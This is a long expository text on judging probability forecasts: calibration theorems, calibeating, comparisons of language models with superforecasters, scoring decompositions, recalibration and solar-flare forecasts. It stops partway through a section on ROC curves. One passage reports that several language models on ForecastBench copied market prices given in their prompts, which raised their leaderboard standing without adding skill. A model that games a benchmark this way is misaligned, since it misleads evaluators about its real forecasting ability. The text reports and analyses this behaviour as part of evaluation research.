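*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who may randomise can pass a calibration test even when an adversary picks the outcomes. For any sequence of outcomes, the forecaster can bring stated probabilities and observed frequencies as close together as desired in the long run, without knowing anything about the weather. Several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result could not be true, according to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), and it took seven years to be published.

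The theorem requires the adversary to fix today's weather before seeing today's forecast. The adversary may know the forecaster's method, all past weather and forecasts, and the probabilities with which the forecaster will choose today's number. But if the forecaster is equally likely to say 49% or 51%, the adversary cannot arrange rain for only one of them. An adversary who saw the number first could go back to the below-50% rule and win.

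Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker", and has four steps.

1. Make the game finite. It lasts T days, and the forecaster may use only N probabilities. With N = 10 these are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The forecaster's penalty is the average distance between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by how often each probability was used.
2. Suppose the rainmaker has to reveal their strategy first, including any randomisation. The forecaster can then calculate the true chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted value. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the penalty, or 5 percentage points when N = 10.
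3. Allow for luck. By the same argument about uncorrelated errors as in Dawid's theorem, chance adds at most ½√(N/T) to the expected penalty. If T = N³, this is also 1/(2N), so the total is at most 1/N.
4. Apply von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. In a finite game, if a player can achieve a certain result against every randomised strategy that the opponent reveals in advance, then the player also has a single randomised strategy that achieves it against all of them. The forecaster therefore no longer needs to know the rainmaker's strategy.

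The proof guarantees an expected error of at most 10 percentage points after 1,000 days and 5 points after 8,000. A guarantee of 1 point requires a million days, or more than 2,700 years. These figures are for the worst case, and ordinary weather isn't chosen to make the forecaster fail.

### Correcting the record

Hart's proof shows that a suitable strategy exists but not what it is. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple one. For each permitted probability x, the forecaster keeps track of the gap

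G(x) = rainy days after forecasts of x − x × number of forecasts of x.

If the gap for some probability is zero, the forecaster announces that probability. Otherwise, there are always two neighbouring probabilities where it has rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. The forecaster announces one of the two at random, with chances inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps.

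Suppose it rained on 6 of 10 days with a 40% forecast and on 6 of 20 days with a 50% forecast. The gaps are 6 − 4 = 2 and 6 − 10 = −4, so the forecaster says 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3. With a = 1 for rain and a = 0 for a dry day, the expected change in the sum of squared gaps is about

2 × [⅔ × 2 × (a − 0.4) + ⅓ × (−4) × (a − 0.5)] = 0.27,

whether or not it rains. If the forecaster had simply said 50% and the day had stayed dry, the corresponding figure would have been 4. The approximation leaves out at most 1 a day, which is negligible because lasting miscalibration requires the sum to grow with the square of the number of days. A finer grid of probabilities reduces the remaining error.

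This calculation only corrects miscalibration in the past record, so Foster and Hart call it "backcasting". It uses no information about tomorrow's weather. On a fine grid, the forecaster chooses randomly between values as close as 69% and 70%, so a user would hardly notice the randomness.

Randomising is necessary only because the usual definition treats 69.9% and 70% as separate forecasts. Foster and Hart also define continuous calibration, which pools neighbouring forecasts smoothly. They prove that a deterministic forecaster can guarantee this weaker form of calibration, even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the weather.

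### Why calibration cannot certify expertise

An evaluator who checks only calibration cannot tell this forecaster from one who knows the true chance of rain every day. Once the reliability term is close to zero, the ignorant forecaster's Brier score is at most about the score from always forecasting the base rate, but the calibration guarantee does not ensure a lower score than that.

Stricter checks help less than one might expect. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% fails when an evaluator checks odd and even days separately. If two dry days alternate with two wet days, the same forecaster passes that check but fails one limited to days that follow two dry days. But in their survey *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) describe a proof that a forecaster who randomises can pass every check of this kind that a computer could carry out, given an infinite record.

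Sandroni published a more general result in 2003. Suppose a test is decided after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who states the true probabilities nearly always passes. Then someone who knows nothing about the subject can pass it just as reliably. The proof again uses a minimax theorem. Keeping the test secret does not help in principle, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests.

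These results assume unlimited computing power. Fortnow and Vohra devised a test that runs quickly, but that a forecaster with no knowledge could pass only with an efficient way to factor large numbers.

Comparing forecasters is a more practical solution. Feinberg and Stewart proposed checking each forecaster's calibration separately for each forecast that a rival made. Suppose it rains every other day, and one forecaster sees the pattern while another always says 50%. It rains every time the first says 100%, which shows that the second's 50% is miscalibrated on those days. A proper score also distinguishes the two forecasters. But with only one forecaster to judge, a Brier score of 0.25 could mean either that the forecaster missed a pattern or that there was none to find.

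### Should forecasters aim for calibration?

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), Seidenfeld had already argued against treating calibration as a goal. His long-run argument starts from Dawid's theorem. If every coherent forecaster who gets feedback is certain of being calibrated eventually, calibration gives them no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another.

Seidenfeld objected that rewarding calibration encourages dishonesty in the short run, because a calibration score is not proper. Suppose a forecaster has said 50% on nine days, five of them wet, and believes that the chance of rain on the tenth and last day is 10%. An honest forecast puts that day in a group of its own, where the observed frequency must be 0% or 100%. Saying 50% instead will probably bring the existing group to exactly five wet days out of ten.

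| Forecast on the last day | Expected reliability term for all ten days | Expected Brier penalty for the last day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (honest) | 0.012 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.25 |

The dishonest forecast improves expected calibration but leaves out what the forecaster knows about the day. Seidenfeld also warned against using surveys to recalibrate people without considering how the questions are related. If many answers depend on the same fact, one mistake about it can look like a general bias.

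*The calibration question* (1984) objects more radically that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any particular event. It proposes defining calibration for a person's whole body of opinion, and shows that every coherent person meets this definition. Calibration in that sense could not distinguish between two coherent forecasters.

Foster and Hart defend calibration as useful to people who act on forecasts. A traveller who arrives in a new city can decide to carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 70%, but the rule works only if 70% means the same there as at home. Calibration also lets one team in a company make forecasts and another act on them without knowing how the first team works. They describe a large online retailer whose old forecasts were too low, so its purchasing team had learned to buy more than was forecast. When the company switched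 to a more accurate and well-calibrated model, it lost money until the purchasing team stopped adjusting.

This defence does not answer Seidenfeld's point about incentives, but it does not need to, because users can benefit from calibrated forecasts even if rewarding forecasters for calibration alone would be a mistake. However, the traveller's 70% rule is no help if the local forecaster, like Ana, says 30% every morning.

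### Calibeating

A forecaster with knowledge of the outcomes could become calibrated by following Foster and Hart's randomising method, but would have to ignore that knowledge. In *Calibeating*, they ask whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing expertise. They describe a forecast as sorting days into groups and labelling each group with a probability. Refinement measures how well the forecaster sorts the days, which reflects expertise.

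Recalibrating a finished record replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the days when that forecast was given, which lowers the Brier score by the reliability term. Calibeating a rival means achieving the same improvement day by day, without knowing the future. Each day, the forecaster waits for the rival's forecast and replaces it with the frequency of rain on all previous days when the rival gave that forecast.

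The cautious forecaster says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. A calibeater has no record to use on the first two days, so it says 50% on both. After that, it has always rained when the cautious forecaster said 75% and never when the cautious forecaster said 25%, so the calibeater says 100% and 0% instead. Over 100 days, the calibeater's Brier score is 0.005, compared with 0.0625 for the cautious forecaster.

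The method works because learning each label costs little. Let y₁ to yₙ be the outcomes on the n days when the rival gave a particular forecast, and let mᵢ be the average of the first i of them. Foster and Hart use the identity

Σ (yᵢ − mₙ)² = Σ (1 − 1/i)(yᵢ − mᵢ₋₁)².

The left side is the total penalty for someone who knew the final frequency all along. The calibeater's penalty on day i is (yᵢ − mᵢ₋₁)², so the extra penalty that day is at most 1/i. The extra penalties add up to at most 1 + ln n, so their daily average approaches zero as n grows. For a rival who uses ten different probabilities, the calibeater's Brier score is at most about 0.01 above the rival's refinement after 10,000 days. This holds even if an adversary controls both the weather and the rival's forecasts, and the calibeater does not have to randomise.

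The calibeater's own forecasts may still be miscalibrated. To guarantee calibration as well, Foster and Hart run the randomising method separately on each group of days for which the rival gave the same forecast. The resulting forecasts are calibrated in the long run, up to the spacing of the permitted probabilities, and their Brier score is essentially no higher than the rival's refinement.

A calibeater can also use several rivals by grouping the days on which they gave the same combination of forecasts. In the long run, this matches or beats the refinement of every rival, but the number of groups grows quickly. Three rivals who each use 11 probabilities can produce 1,331 combinations, many of which would have occurred on few or no past days. Foster and Hart give more complex methods that need less data.

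If anyone can achieve calibration without knowledge and correct a rival's labels as they go, a good calibration record is poor evidence of skill. Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing experts by the Brier score, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) again treats refinement as the measure of a forecaster's expertise. Like ordinary recalibration, calibeating cannot add the ability to sort days if the rival lacks it.

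## World events forecast by people and language models

Organisers of forecasting tournaments on elections, wars, prices and other world events already rank experts by proper scores, as Foster and Hart advise. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now compete in these tournaments against some of the best human forecasters.

### How tournaments pose and score questions

Each question needs a definite event and a deadline. One question from September 2025 was whether the American public health agency would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before the end of the year. After the deadline, the organisers record the answer and score every forecast.

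The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares forecasts by language models and people. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, a new round of 500 questions starts every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from public statistics, such as whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average. The other half are market questions, taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price works as a probability forecast. On the main leaderboard, competitors may use web search and other tools. For market questions, they also receive the market price from ten days before the forecast deadline.

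Competitors answer different questions at different times, so the organisers adjust Brier scores for difficulty. On market questions, they subtract the market's own Brier score on the day forecasts were due. If the market said 80%, a forecaster said 60% and the event did not happen, the adjusted score is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. A negative score means that the forecaster beat the market. On dataset questions, the organisers estimate difficulty from how well other forecasters did. They publish results as a Brier Index:

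Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A forecaster who always says 50% gets 50, and a perfect one gets 100.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a separate tournament called FutureEval. Bots, which are programs built around language models, have an hour and a half to answer each question. Ten professional forecasters have three days for a sample of the same questions and can discuss them. Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots and combines each side into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If the bot team gave the actual outcome a probability of b and the human team gave it h, the bots' head-to-head score is

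100 × ln(b/h).

The bot team's score is 100 times the difference between its logarithmic score and the human team's. If the bots gave 60% to an event that happened and the humans gave it 70%, the bots score about −15.

### Language models against superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 they still led ForecastBench, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best language model. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system, which searches for news and combines several models, was also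 the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reported that by 11 August its Brier Index on those questions was 76.6, compared with 75.6 for superforecasters.

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the human scores all come from July 2024. The superforecasters and the current systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. The superforecasters also rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although experiments have shown that teams do better. The institute values market questions as tests of judgement about unusual events, but Good Judgment notes that some of them depend on figures in a database, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It also complains that nobody had checked whether the top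 systems were copying market prices.

The institute had warned that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

On Metaculus, people and bots answer the same questions in the same season, so the comparison does not depend on an old human record. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's tournaments as evidence that professionals were still winning by a large margin, but the two latest results, published since then, were much closer. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) covers the spring season, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers the summer season.

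| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome 82% of the probability the professionals gave it. For a score of −1.25, the figure is 99%. The spring result covers 99 questions and has a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37, which rules out a large average advantage for either team. The summer difference was also far from significant (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

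The best AI systems have therefore caught up with top human forecasters on standard questions about world events. Alexander (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* and asks how well this success carries over to other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Expected calibration error

A ranking by score does not show whether forecasters lose points through poor calibration or because they fail to separate likely events from unlikely ones. Machine-learning researchers often measure calibration on its own with the expected calibration error (ECE):

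ECE = Σ (n_k/N) |p_k − o_k|.

Bin k contains n_k of the N forecasts, p_k is their average probability, and o_k is the fraction of them for which the event happened. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance between the points of a reliability diagram and the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Murphy's reliability term averages the squares of the same distances.

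A forecaster who always states the base rate o has an ECE of zero, because there is only one bin and its p_k and o_k both equal o. In the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, 33% of yes-or-no questions resolved Yes. Always forecasting 33% would have given an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.22. Forecasting 90% before every Yes and 10% before every No would have given a worse ECE, 0.10, but a much better Brier score, 0.01.

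A forecaster can get a low expected calibration error (ECE) without knowing the exact base rate in advance. About 70% of questions on Metaculus's main feed have resolved No, and a forecaster who relied on that figure to give every question a 30% chance of Yes would have had an ECE of 0.03.

Random variation in outcomes also raises ECE less for constant forecasts than for varied ones. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster spreads 350 forecasts evenly over ten bins, each bin has 35 outcomes, and the expected ECE is about 0.05. A forecaster who always gives the correct long-run frequency of 33% has all 350 outcomes in one bin and an expected ECE of about 0.02.

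### Do models lose through poor calibration or poor sorting?

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used Murphy's decomposition to separate calibration from resolution. They gave six Claude and Qwen models the text of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions on nine subjects, without news or market prices. Half the questions had resolved by the end of 2024, so the models could have seen the answers in their training data. The other half resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, almost all of them after the training data of the two Claude Opus models ended.

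Li and colleagues give the decomposition only for "Opus", without specifying the version or the number of bins:

| Questions resolved | Reliability term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| From 30 June 2025 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

On the later questions, perfect recalibration would have lowered the score only from 0.193 to 0.181. Only better sorting could have lowered it further. The model's resolution was 0.034 out of a possible 0.215. Part of that shortfall was unavoidable because nobody could have predicted every outcome, but poor sorting still raised the score far more than poor calibration did.

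The model's Brier score was better on the later questions, even though it sorted them less well, because its calibration had improved and the uncertainty term was lower. Its advantage over a constant forecast of the base rate fell slightly, from 0.026 to 0.022.

These models had no access to news, which makes a large difference. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that runs several searches and forecasts for each question. On 64 prediction markets that closed in August 2025, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Uncertainty minus resolution cannot exceed 0.25, so miscalibration accounted for at least 0.11 of the score without search. The sample is small, but it shows that a model without current news can also be badly miscalibrated.

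In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) plan to decompose the scores of models with web search. Each model will make about 350 forecasts, in 50 rounds of seven Polymarket questions, and the analysis will use ten bins. So far they have published only a simulation that uses the names of real models as placeholders. Its figures show how the terms of the decomposition behave in a record of this size, but they do not measure any model's ability.

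| Simulated forecaster | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring forecaster | 0.011 | 0.065 | 0.195 |
| Market price | 0.008 | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| Market price with added errors | 0.006 | 0.048 | 0.207 |
| Random numbers | 0.096 | 0.009 | 0.338 |

Adding errors to the market price reduced resolution but slightly improved the reliability term. An evaluator who compared only calibration would therefore have ranked the worse forecaster above the market.

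Chance noticeably affects both the reliability and resolution terms. The random numbers contain no information, yet their measured resolution is 0.009, more than the difference between the best forecaster and the market. With 350 forecasts spread over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect a reliability term of about 0.005. With 1,500 forecasts, the expected term is about 0.001, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the 0.012 in the Opus results.

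### Copying the market price

A forecaster who copies market prices has the same reliability diagram as the market. If events priced at 70% happen 70% of the time, so do events with a copied forecast of 70%. The copied forecasts also have the same resolution as the prices, because they separate likely events from unlikely ones equally well. A user who can see the prices learns nothing from the copies, but neither the reliability term nor the resolution term in Murphy's decomposition shows this.

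As with Siegert's forecasts of European summers, the solution is to compare the forecaster with a stronger reference than the base rate. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov subtract the forecaster's Brier score from the market's. Because both answered the same questions, the uncertainty terms cancel, leaving

edge = (forecaster's resolution − market's resolution)
+ (market's reliability term − forecaster's reliability term).

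A forecaster who copies the current price has an edge of zero. Small edges take many questions to detect. If forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 percentage points, an evaluator needs about 350 questions for an 80% chance of detecting an edge of 0.02, and about 1,400 for an edge of 0.01.

Bastani and colleagues found that several language models on ForecastBench copied the market prices in their prompts. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying put GPT-4.5 ahead of newer models on market questions.

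Dominus calculated what copying is worth on the benchmark:

| Forecasts on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| 50% every time | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copies of the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Being given the market price improved the models' scores by more than 16 points, but they would have scored better still by submitting that price unchanged. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than the unchanged price would have.

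Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due, a harder standard because that price was ten days newer than the one in the prompt. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the price when tested individually (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus considers those tests fair because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis.

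Close agreement with the market price does not prove that a system copied it, since well-informed forecasters often agree. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations. Good Judgment's question about the top systems can therefore be only partly answered. Cassi's system consults the price and may revise its forecast when the two differ, but simply copying the price would have scored almost six points less.

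A forecaster can score worse than the market and still add information. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 322 questions from active prediction markets, forecasting each on five dates. Its Brier score was 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. A weighted average of the two, with about one third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, better than either alone.

Other comparisons are less favourable to AI systems. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026; not the Murphy of the decomposition) compares Murphy's own system and four others with the market price on 200 ForecastBench market questions. Only Murphy's system was significantly better than the price, with a Brier Index of 85.2 against 81.5.

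### Easy questions and pooled topics

The choice of questions affects every measure discussed so far. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. Such questions can make a forecaster look skilful.

Suppose a forecaster answers 100 hard questions, saying 70% on half of them and 30% on the other half. The events given 70% happen 60% of the time, and those given 30% happen 40% of the time. The forecaster also says 1% on 300 questions about very unlikely events, and three of those events happen.

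| Record | ECE | Brier score | Score for always stating the base rate | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hard questions | 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0% |
| 300 near-certain questions | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0% |
| All 400 questions | 0.025 | 0.070 | 0.115 | 39% |

The forecaster does no better than the base rate on either set but appears to have 39% skill on the combined record. Adding the near-certain questions also cuts the ECE by three quarters. The apparent skill comes entirely from recognising that some events were very unlikely, and this might be obvious to everyone. An evaluator can avoid this problem by scoring the two sets separately or by comparing each forecast with the market price for the same question.

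A changing mix of questions can also move the score of a forecaster who has stopped forecasting. Before converting an adjusted market score to the Brier Index, ForecastBench adds the market's average Brier score across all the questions. The superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173 did not change between April and August 2026. But the market's average score rose to 0.0769 as harder questions resolved, which gave the superforecasters an index of

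100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6,

down from 80.3 in April.

Combining topics can hide miscalibration too. Suppose a forecaster says 70% on 100 questions about politics and 100 about economics:

| Topic | Stated chance | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 70% | 100 | 55 | 55% |
| Economics | 70% | 100 | 85 | 85% |
| Both | 70% | 200 | 140 | 70% |

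The combined point lies on the diagonal, so the ECE is zero, even though the forecasts are off by 15 percentage points on each topic. Recalibrating the combined record would change nothing, but recalibrating each topic separately would replace 70% with 55% for politics and 85% for economics, and lower the Brier score from 0.210 to 0.188.

Drawing a separate reliability diagram for each topic takes more data than many forecasting records contain. Of the 1,502 later questions in the study by Li and colleagues, only 64 were about politics and 34 about geopolitics.

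### Platt scaling and extremising

Platt scaling is a form of recalibration that needs less data than estimating a frequency for each bin, because it fits only two numbers. It works with log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero for a probability of 50%. The corrected probability p′ satisfies

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b.

If a is above 1, the correction pushes probabilities away from 50%, which helps an underconfident forecaster. If a is below 1, it pulls them towards 50%. Changing b raises or lowers all the probabilities, which can correct overforecasting or underforecasting. With b = 0 and a = √3, a value that Alur and colleagues took from earlier research, the changes are:

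| Original forecast | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected forecast | 50% | 67% | 81% | 92% | 98% |

As long as a is positive, the order of the forecasts stays the same, so Platt scaling does not improve the sorting of questions.

Extremising means pushing an averaged forecast towards 0 or 1. A common method averages the forecasters' log odds and multiplies the result by a number d greater than 1. Alur and colleagues show that this is Platt scaling of the average, with a = d and b = 0.

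An average can be too cautious even if every forecaster is calibrated. Suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises the probability to 70%. Each piece alone gives odds of 7 to 3, so both together give 49 to 9, or a probability of 84%. The average of the two forecasts is 70%, and extremising it with d = 2 gives 84%. If both had found the same evidence, 70% would have been right and extremising would have made the forecast overconfident.

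Alur and colleagues found that language models tend to hedge towards 50%. On 498 ForecastBench questions, their averaged forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. Extremising with a coefficient of √3 lowered it to 0.1085, and Platt scaling of the ordinary average lowered it to 0.1076. They did not fit √3 to these questions, so overfitting does not explain the gain from extremising. Fitting the correction to a different set of questions gave a smaller improvement, to 0.1104. Extremising also improved superforecasters' median forecasts, for which the best coefficient was 1.72, almost √3.

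Other teams found less benefit from recalibration. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, Cassi's developers report that they do not recalibrate because current models are already broadly well calibrated. Kevin Murphy found that Platt scaling made no significant difference to his system, although on dataset questions it helped a simpler model that did not use search. He got better results by fitting a separate b for each source of questions. On some sources nearly every question had the same answer, so extreme forecasts were justified, but a single correction for all sources made them less extreme. On another set of questions, moving his averaged forecasts towards 50%, the opposite of extremising, improved them.

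Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots recalibrate their forecasts and cap extreme probabilities. This does not show that recalibration made them win, and bot makers in the spring 2026 survey disagreed about whether extremising helps. If events with a 70% forecast already happen 70% of the time, extremising the forecast to about 81% raises the expected Brier score by about 0.013.

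## Solar-flare forecasts: which forecast serves which decision

A proper score averages penalties over a whole record of forecasts, but a user often has one particular kind of decision to make, such as whether to postpone a satellite manoeuvre because of a possible solar flare. The forecaster with the best average score may not be the best one for that decision.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a user can pay a fixed cost to protect against an event, and suffers a loss if it happens while they are unprotected. Protecting costs the same whatever happens. If the probability of the event is p, not protecting has an expected expense of p × loss. Protecting is therefore cheaper when

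p × loss > cost, or
p > cost / loss.

The user's threshold is the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent. If covering a crop costs 40 and rain would cause 100 in damage, the farmer should cover it whenever the chance of rain is above 40%. If the cover prevents only some of the damage, only the part it prevents counts as the loss.

*GenCast* (2023), which introduced the weather model of that name, credits this decision model to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977). It gives 0.01 to 0.2 as a typical range of ratios for severe weather. The rule minimises average expense, so it does not suit someone whom a single loss could ruin.

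### What forecasters A to D cost three users

Forecasters A to D each gave a probability of rain for the same 100 days, and it rained on 30 of them. A always said 30%, B said 10% or 50%, and C said 0% or 75%. D grouped the days as C did but said 20% instead of 0% and 95% instead of 75%. The table shows what three users would pay in total if each loses 100 on every rainy day without protection.

| Cost of protection | A | B | C | D | Perfect forecasts |
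|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,500 | 1,250 | 600 | 1,500 | 450 |
| 40 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 80 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,200 | 2,400 |

When protection costs 40, D is as useful as C despite its miscalibration. D's 20% forecasts are below the threshold and its 95% forecasts are above it, so the user makes the same decisions as with C.

When protection costs 15, the user should do nothing on the 60 days when C's forecast is 0%. D's forecast for those days is 20%, so a user who follows it pays for protection every time, and it never rains. When protection costs 80, a user who follows D's 95% forecast spends 3,200 on protection over 40 days and prevents losses of only 3,000. Miscalibration harms users whose threshold lies between the stated probability and the observed frequency, because it changes their decision.

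Some users gain nothing from a sharper forecast. C's forecasts are much sharper than A's, but neither forecaster ever gives a probability above 80%, so a user whose protection costs 80 never protects and pays 3,000 with either.

Researchers often convert these expenses to a scale of economic value:

value = (expense without forecasts − expense with them) / (expense without forecasts − expense with perfect ones).

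A user without forecasts either always protects or never does, whichever is cheaper. Perfect forecasts have a value of 1, and forecasts no better than climatology have a value of 0. *Beyond Mean Solar Wind Conditions* (2026) uses this scale for forecasts of disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field. D's value is 0 for the user whose protection costs 15, 0.78 for the one whose protection costs 40, and −0.33 for the one whose protection costs 80.

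Forecasts that are perfectly calibrated on a record cannot have negative value on that record. For each group of days with the same forecast, the user takes the action that costs less over those days, so the total cannot exceed the cost of taking one action every day.

### When one forecaster is at least as good for every user

C costs each of the three users no more than A or B does. The same is true for any other cost and loss, because anyone who has C's forecasts could turn them into forecasts like B's by relabelling days at random:

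| C's forecast | Days | Relabelled as 10% | Relabelled as 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 43.3 | 16.7 |
| 75% | 40 | 6.7 | 33.3 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Expected rainy days | 30 | 5 | 25 |

To do this, they would change a forecast of 75% to 50% with probability 5/6 and to 10% otherwise. They would change a forecast of 0% to 50% with probability 5/18 and to 10% otherwise. On average, the changed forecasts have the same number of days and rainy days in each group as B's record, so they are as useful to every user as B's forecasts. Because these changes only discard information, a user who acts directly on C's calibrated forecasts does at least as well as one who uses B's.

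Bröcker calls a forecaster sufficient for another if random relabelling of this kind can reproduce the other's record. DeGroot and Fienberg introduced the idea in 1982. If both forecasters are calibrated, the sufficient one is also said to be at least as refined. Bröcker proves that a sufficient forecaster has at least as much resolution as the other under every strictly proper score.

Sufficiency concerns only the information in the forecasts. D is sufficient for B because D sorts the days exactly as C does, but using D still costs more than using B when protection costs 15 or 80. Bröcker warns that a score can rank two miscalibrated forecasters in either order, even if one is sufficient for the other.

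Many pairs of forecasters cannot be ordered this way, even when one's forecasts have a larger variance. Suppose a calibrated forecaster E gives a 100% chance of rain on 20 days, all of them rainy, and a 12.5% chance on the other 80, of which 10 are rainy.

| Forecaster | Variance of forecasts | Brier score | Expense at cost 15 | At cost 40 | At cost 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.135 | 0.075 | 600 | 1,600 | 3,000 |
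| E | 0.1225 | 0.0875 | 1,300 | 1,800 | 2,600 |

C has the larger variance and the better Brier score, but E saves 400 for the user whose protection costs 80. C identifies days that are certain to be dry, which helps users with low thresholds, and E identifies days that are certain to be wet, which helps users with high ones. Blurring C's forecasts could not produce a group of days with a 100% chance of rain, since C's highest forecast is 75%, and blurring E's could not produce a group with a 0% chance.

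Each day, a user of calibrated forecasts expects to pay the smaller of the cost of protection and p × loss, where p is the forecast probability of a flare. A more refined forecaster gives users an average expense at least as low for every possible cost of protection. The variance of the forecasts combines the comparisons at all these costs into a single number, so a forecaster can have a larger variance and still be worse for some users.

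### Four forecasts of solar flares

Solar flares are bursts of radiation from the Sun that can disrupt radio and radar and endanger astronauts. Scientists classify them by peak X-ray intensity. An M-class flare is at least ten times as intense as the weakest C-class flare, and an X-class flare at least a hundred times. Leka, Park and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. II*, collected daily forecasts for 2016 and 2017 from the organisations that issue them. They found that no forecasting method was best overall, because the ranking depended on the size of flare and the performance measure used.

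*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, by Dimitriadis, Gneiting, Jordan and Vogel, examines four of these forecasters more closely. People edit or write the forecasts at NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, and at SIDC, the solar centre of the Royal Observatory of Belgium. ASSA, from South Korea, and MCSTAT, from Trinity College Dublin, use the past flaring rates of similar regions on the Sun. All four forecast the probability of a flare of class C or stronger within the next day, which occurred on 30.3% of the 577 days with complete records.

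The miscalibration and discrimination terms below come from CORP, the method used for Niamey. The last column is the Brier score after recalibration.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Recalibrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | 0.144 | 0.449 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.138 |
| SIDC | 0.172 | 0.515 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.158 |
| ASSA | 0.184 | Infinite | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.176 |
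| MCSTAT | 0.193 | 0.587 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.159 |

A constant forecast of the base rate would have a Brier score of 0.211, so all four forecasters did better than that.

### Reliability diagrams, ROC curves and Murphy curves

The paper recommends drawing three plots together. In the reliability diagram, the curves for NOAA and ASSA stay mostly inside their 90% consistency bands, while SIDC and MCSTAT overforecast. Flares tend to cluster, so the bands may be too narrow. The diagram gives little reason to prefer NOAA to ASSA, although NOAA's discrimination term is twice ASSA's.

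The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows discrimination. For each possible threshold, the evaluator treats every forecast above it as an alarm and calculates

hit rate = share of event days with an alarm
false alarm rate = share of other days with an alarm.

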